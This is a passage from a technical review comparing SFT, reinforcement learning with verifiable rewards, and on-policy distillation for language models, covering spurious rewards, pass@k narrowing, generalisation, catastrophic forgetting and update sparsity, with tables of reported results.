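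Swamy and colleagues tested this by closing the gap in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge. The online advantage shrank to about 1%. However, a two-word output also leaves almost no room for errors to compound, so the advantage would also shrink if it came from the mismatch between training and use.

The second test avoids this problem. It kept full-length summaries but scored them by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human summary. Judging a summary then requires knowing the human one, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online training gave no improvement, even though the model trained on its own text and another round of offline training helped slightly. Training on fresh text is evidently not enough by itself. But a learned judge of ROUGE-L probably grades new summaries inaccurately, so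 the test doesn't rule out that fresh text would help if the grades were accurate.

The equivalence does not cover RLVR with a true checker. Each program run or comparison with a known answer adds information that no demonstration contained. In maths, judging an answer is also far easier than writing one, since it means comparing two numbers rather than solving the problem.

### The same reward with different samples

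In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) kept the reward fixed within each task and varied how recently the model had written its training text. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and training on fresher samples led to short answers faster. In another, the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote, and freshness made little difference. The value of fresh samples depended on how much the model's outputs had to change. If the reward mostly favours outputs that the model rarely produces, samples from its earlier versions contain few of them.

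They also studied what they call a negative gradient, an update that directly lowers the probability of bad outputs. DPO uses one, and on fixed preference data it improved the model more than SFT on the preferred answers alone. As with fresh samples, the advantage largely disappeared when the starting model already favoured the kind of answer that earned the reward. Combining fresh samples with a negative gradient worked best in their length tasks that required a large change.

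Lowering a bad output's probability doesn't guarantee that a good output becomes more probable. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable. The gap between them widened, but the freed probability went to other outputs.

With completely fresh samples, a negative gradient doesn't change the average update at all. Suppose a right answer earns $r = 1$ and a wrong one earns 0. Training only on the right answers, each with the same weight, gives the left side of

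$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

and reinforcement learning with a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, gives the right side. The two are equal because $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise, which can matter a great deal with few samples. But filtered SFT and reinforcement learning differ on average only if the samples are old, if training reuses them, or if the filter gives some prompts more weight than others. Filtered SFT in practice usually does at least one of these, as STaR did in the SCoRe ablation.

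In the newer maths results from Sabbaghi and colleagues, neither rewards nor fixed solutions were clearly better. GRPO, which uses rewards, beat SFT on fixed solutions by 3.8 points on held-out problems from the training collection, but SFT was 1.0 to 2.1 points better on the three competitions. The two methods differ in the information they give the student as well as in sampling, because fixed solutions show the student steps it might never have tried.

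### When the reward is random

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training with rewards that carry no information about correctness can still improve a model's accuracy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO raised its accuracy on the 500-problem MATH test by 29.1 points when the rewards were correct and by 21.4 points when they were random. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format raised it by 13.8.

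By the argument above, a random reward has an average update of zero, so the improvement must come from another part of the training. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping in GRPO, which stops an update from moving a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio since the model wrote the text. With a limit of 20% either way, a token that starts at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. For a token that starts at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise, but it does stop its fall at 72%. Random updates up and down therefore no longer cancel, and tokens that were already likely become more likely. This makes the model more accurate if its usual habits are good ones.

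Subtracting the two gains suggests that knowing which answers were right added about 8 of the 29 points. The rest may not have needed any training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers describe a prompt that improved this model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that if reinforcement learning is said to improve a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few examples in its prompt.

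Other replies disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen test problems in training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts, which it traces to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, which would also be true if the model had newly learned the answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipping is involved, but concludes that under random rewards it mainly changes the model's entropy. It argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's data, since none of its datasets appears among Qwen's listed sources, but this does not rule out contamination of the test.

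All of these explanations limit what one can infer from an improvement in a Qwen2.5-Math model. The follow-up post reports that the effect doesn't generalise to other models, so random rewards can't replace correct ones, but they are a useful control. Ding and Zhang's success with fixed penalties and no teacher suggests that distillation experiments need a similar control.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

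If even a random reward can bring out abilities a model already has, a correct reward might mostly do the same. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that current RLVR works this way. It reports that the base model can already generate the reasoning found in RLVR-trained models, and that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Six popular RLVR algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

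Average accuracy hides this kind of narrowing, but pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, can show it. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%.

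A base model can have a high pass@k without being able to reason its way to the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. And if a model finds a solution only once in 1,000 attempts, making it find that solution reliably is a real improvement for someone who asks once, even if the solution isn't strictly new.

The available comparisons don't settle the question. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter student had the same pass@64 on AIME before and after reinforcement learning, as the argument predicts. But in Sabbaghi and colleagues' programming experiments, GRPO raised pass@10 on HumanEval from 82.5% to 87.9%, more than any form of distillation did, while distillation with reverse KL lowered it slightly to 81.8%. Ten attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, but given this result, on-policy distillation can't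 be assumed to broaden what a student can do. Its usual update, like a reward, can hardly teach the student something it never tries.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can go beyond the base model. A curriculum presents training problems in a planned order, often from easy to hard. In principle, this could help the model learn new solutions. Suppose a hard problem needs two steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. Sixteen attempts then include a full solution in only about 0.16% of cases, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. If easier problems first raise the success rate on one step to 90%, sixteen attempts include a full solution about 13% of the time. The base model could have produced that solution, but only about once in 10,000 attempts, so whether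 it counts as new depends on how many attempts, $k$, one allows the base model.

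## Are earlier skills kept, and do the gains carry to other tasks?

A model that trains on its own answers to maths problems encounters its own prefixes only after maths prompts. Because all tasks share the same parameters, each update can also change how the model handles chat and programming prompts, which are absent from this training. Fixing the prefix mismatch on one task therefore does not guarantee good performance on others. The new skill may fail on a changed version of the task, or training may damage skills the model already had. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats these as complementary questions, and researchers have reported an advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT on both.

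### Changed rules and changed pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether skills learned through SFT and RL carry over when the task changes. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model used compass directions in training and relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. Other tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. The SFT and RL runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already undergone some SFT, and used equal compute.

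| Change in the test | Start | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep to be only a failure to generalise, because the starting model could already give relative directions. After SFT, it probably kept answering "north" where the prompt allowed only "left" or "right", which would make every step wrong no matter how well it followed the route. If so, SFT damaged the model's existing ability to follow instructions in the prompt.

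Besides the source of the text, the gains from reinforcement learning depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after comments from an automatic checker, and on how much SFT came first. In the text version of the card game, training with one round of checking raised the score under the new rule by 0.5 points, while ten rounds raised it by 6.0 points with the same compute. Without SFT, the model's answers were so disorganised that reinforcement learning failed, and after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule.

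Chu and colleagues compared two whole training procedures, which differed in their text, feedback and practice at revising. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the generalization gap between the two methods by filtering the SFT data. If that works, the gap depends partly on which examples SFT uses. Piskorz and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of text source alone. On their harder arithmetic puzzles, student models did better after training on text close to their own.

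### Distance from the starting model

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during new training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured it by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or SFT, varying the learning rate and batch size, and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old skills. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. SFT also improved it but weakened old skills, most sharply when the new task was maths, where the example solutions came from DeepSeek's R1. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

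They found that they could predict forgetting from

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one, and $x$ a prompt from the new task. A developer can measure this distance without any data from the old tasks. In a small image classifier, a curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models for 71%. Measures of how far the classifier's weights had moved accounted for at most 58%.

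Reinforcement learning might stay close to the starting model because a reward for correct answers doesn't favour any particular method of reaching them. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by a second 10% and by a third 0.1%, and otherwise fails. The closest model that always succeeds, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, drops the failures and keeps the three methods in proportion, at about 75%, 25% and 0.2%. Its divergence from the starting model is $-\log 0.401$, or 0.9. If the SFT examples all use the third method, the trained model also solves the problem every time, but it has to move nearly all its probability to that method, and its divergence approaches $-\log 0.001$, or 6.9.

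Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training finds this nearest solution under idealised conditions, which neural networks don't generally meet. They also showed that SFT can find it. For the image classifier, they calculated the correct labels that required the least change from the starting model, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a classifier already trained by reinforcement learning matched that classifier's trade-off. In these experiments, forgetting depended on the model's final behaviour, and training on its own outputs was only one way to produce that behaviour.

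A chemistry experiment also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it penalises wrong answers. The penalty doesn't seem to be the reason. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that penalised another model's wrong answers behaved like SFT.

### Ruling out other explanations

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) investigated which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or Countdown puzzles, then measured the average loss in performance on the other tasks, maths and two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with wrong answers filtered out. Each table cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the loss elsewhere, in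 percentage points; a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and method | Instructions | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
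| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, doesn't compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little, so this comparison, known as advantage estimation, can't be what protects old skills. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy text is the main reason models keep old skills.

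They tested this with three kinds of SFT. One used the larger model's text, another used correct answers that the student had written before training, and the third had the student write new answers at the start of every epoch. SFT on new answers matched or beat SFT on the larger model's text on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on the student's old answers did not prevent forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on correct answers it had already written to MMLU questions, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

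Such a large loss is odd, because removing a model's wrong answers and training on the rest should lead to the nearest solution. The first epoch on old answers should also be much like the first epoch on fresh ones, since the starting model wrote both sets. The damage may therefore have come from the second epoch on the same answers, or from different learning rate schedules.

These results also weaken the link between forgetting and KL distance. Across the models, methods and tasks tested, the correlation was 0.52, so KL distance accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B had forgotten nothing after GRPO on Countdown, even though its KL distance was 70.6, compared with only 39.3 after SFT on its own MMLU answers. KL distance measured on one task is evidently a poor predictor of forgetting on another.

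Some skills that appear lost after SFT may still be in the model. Llama 8B's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The SFT model may have scored zero because it had learned to treat every prompt as a number puzzle, even if it still had its earlier skills.

### Restoring a skill after training on documents

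Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to restore instruction following that SFT had weakened. To build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They tried mixing in ordinary chat prompts answered by the original Qwen3-8B, but no mixture fully preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. With LoRA, which restricts how far the weights can change, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot.

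They then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model, using chat prompts and no company documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored four of the six points that the mixed model had lost in following instructions. The model's score on the documents also rose by five points, though the distillation stage contained nothing about them. The model had probably learned some facts that it could not use well until it answered questions properly again. The table doesn't include a distilled version of the documents-only model, so it doesn't show whether distillation could repair that model's much larger loss.

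In this experiment, SFT on the documents taught the new facts, which neither a reward nor the original model could have supplied. Distillation needed only a copy of the model saved before the damage. The researchers did not report a second stage of SFT on the saved model's chat answers, so the result doesn't show that the repair had to use text generated by the student.

A related experiment gives some reason to think that SFT would have done worse. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. Training on such text produces no change on average, but each batch differs slightly from the average, so the model drifts. The stored answers then no longer come from the current model. On-policy distillation instead moves the student back toward a fixed teacher. Once their predictions match, every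 token's reward is zero, so random variation between batches causes no further updates. GRPO's reward likewise has no effect when all the answers to a prompt score the same. This may help explain why SFT on a model's own correct answers did so much more damage than GRPO in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Small updates from a dense signal

Some researchers have suggested that reinforcement learning protects old skills because it changes few of a model's parameters. The updates might be sparse because the reward signal is sparse. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by examining on-policy distillation, which has a denser signal. They compared 13 before-and-after pairs of models, seven of them from on-policy distillation or close variants. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-1.5B, with DeepScaleR and JustRL as teachers. The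 reinforcement learning rows cover the training of those teachers, which started from the same model.

| Training | Size of the update, relative to the weights | Parameters changed by no more than 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (DeepScaleR) | 0.83% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 0.07% | 78% |
| On-policy distillation (DeepScaleR) | 0.05% | 83% |
| SFT (JustRL) | 0.72% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning (JustRL) | 0.50% | 35% |
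| On-policy distillation (JustRL) | 0.12% | 70% |

In all seven distillation pairs, 64% to 83% of parameters changed by less than the threshold, so sparse updates don't require a sparse reward. Training had changed most of the JustRL teacher's parameters, so a student's update can be sparse even if its teacher's wasn't.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the distillation but trained only the parameters that had visibly changed the first time. Accuracy on two AIME competitions rose from about 27% to a peak of 35.1%, compared with 35.5% for full training. Training the same number of randomly selected parameters reached 32.9%, so most of the gain didn't depend on which parameters they chose. They also kept only the strongest 1% of the directions in which each weight matrix had changed, and rescaled them to the original size. The distilled model kept its gains, while the SFT model's accuracy fell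 below 2%.

Some of the sparsity is probably due to rounding. These comparisons used bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00003 is rounded away, but the same change to a weight near 0.0002 shows up. Rounding would also help explain why visible changes were most common among weights close to zero. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning in a more precise format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

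The distillation updates were small, about one-seventeenth the size of the SFT update in the DeepScaleR comparison. Yu and colleagues leave the question of how update size relates to forgetting for future work. Shenfeld and colleagues found only a weak connection, since some large weight changes caused no forgetting and some small ones did.

### Text source or learning rate?

Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly on who wrote the text, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. A badly chosen learning rate doesn't fully explain the conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and still found that SFT forgot more. Chen and colleagues trained their larger models at 0.000005, half the low rate that Piskorz and colleagues used, and Llama 8B still lost between 28 and 39 points with SFT.

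A more likely explanation is that the experiments gave the models different targets. Piskorz and colleagues' student models learned each task from the same teacher, whoever wrote the training text. If the students end up equally close to the teacher, they should end up about equally far from where they started, and Shenfeld and colleagues' account would predict similar forgetting. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so the model can settle on the solution nearest to where it started, while SFT on another model's answers pulls it towards one particular way of writing. The advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come more from the freedom to reach any correct answer than from who wrote the text.

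The blogger nrehiew's *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes a small experiment in which models had to fix a bug without rewriting the rest of the program. One teacher learned the task by SFT and another by reinforcement learning, and each then taught a student by on-policy distillation. The first two columns of results cover types of bug absent from the training data.

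| Model | Bugs fixed | Unneeded rewriting | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT teacher | 77.5% | 0.450 | 28.6% |
| Student of the SFT teacher | 80.0% | 0.059 | 29.7% |
| Reinforcement learning teacher | 79.2% | 0.063 | 32.0% |
| Student of the reinforcement learning teacher | 78.7% | 0.055 | 31.4% |

nrehiew concludes that on-policy text matters a lot and the teacher less than expected. The results for rewriting support this, because the SFT teacher's student rewrote far less than its teacher did. The results for general programming point the other way, since each student scored closer to its own teacher than to the other one. On-policy text may have helped the new skill carry over to other bugs while the teacher still largely determined what the student forgot. The differences in general programming are only a few points, though, and the experiment is too small to settle the matter.

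The kind of feedback may also affect which learning rates are practical. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the model's own answers at a low learning rate caused less forgetting, but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. Piskorz and colleagues' students learned their tasks at a low rate when trained on the teacher's full probabilities at every token. More information per token may let a student learn enough from small updates, regardless of where the text came from. Testing this would require training the same model with a reward, with single-token SFT and with full teacher probabilities, each over the same range of learning rates, and comparing forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task.
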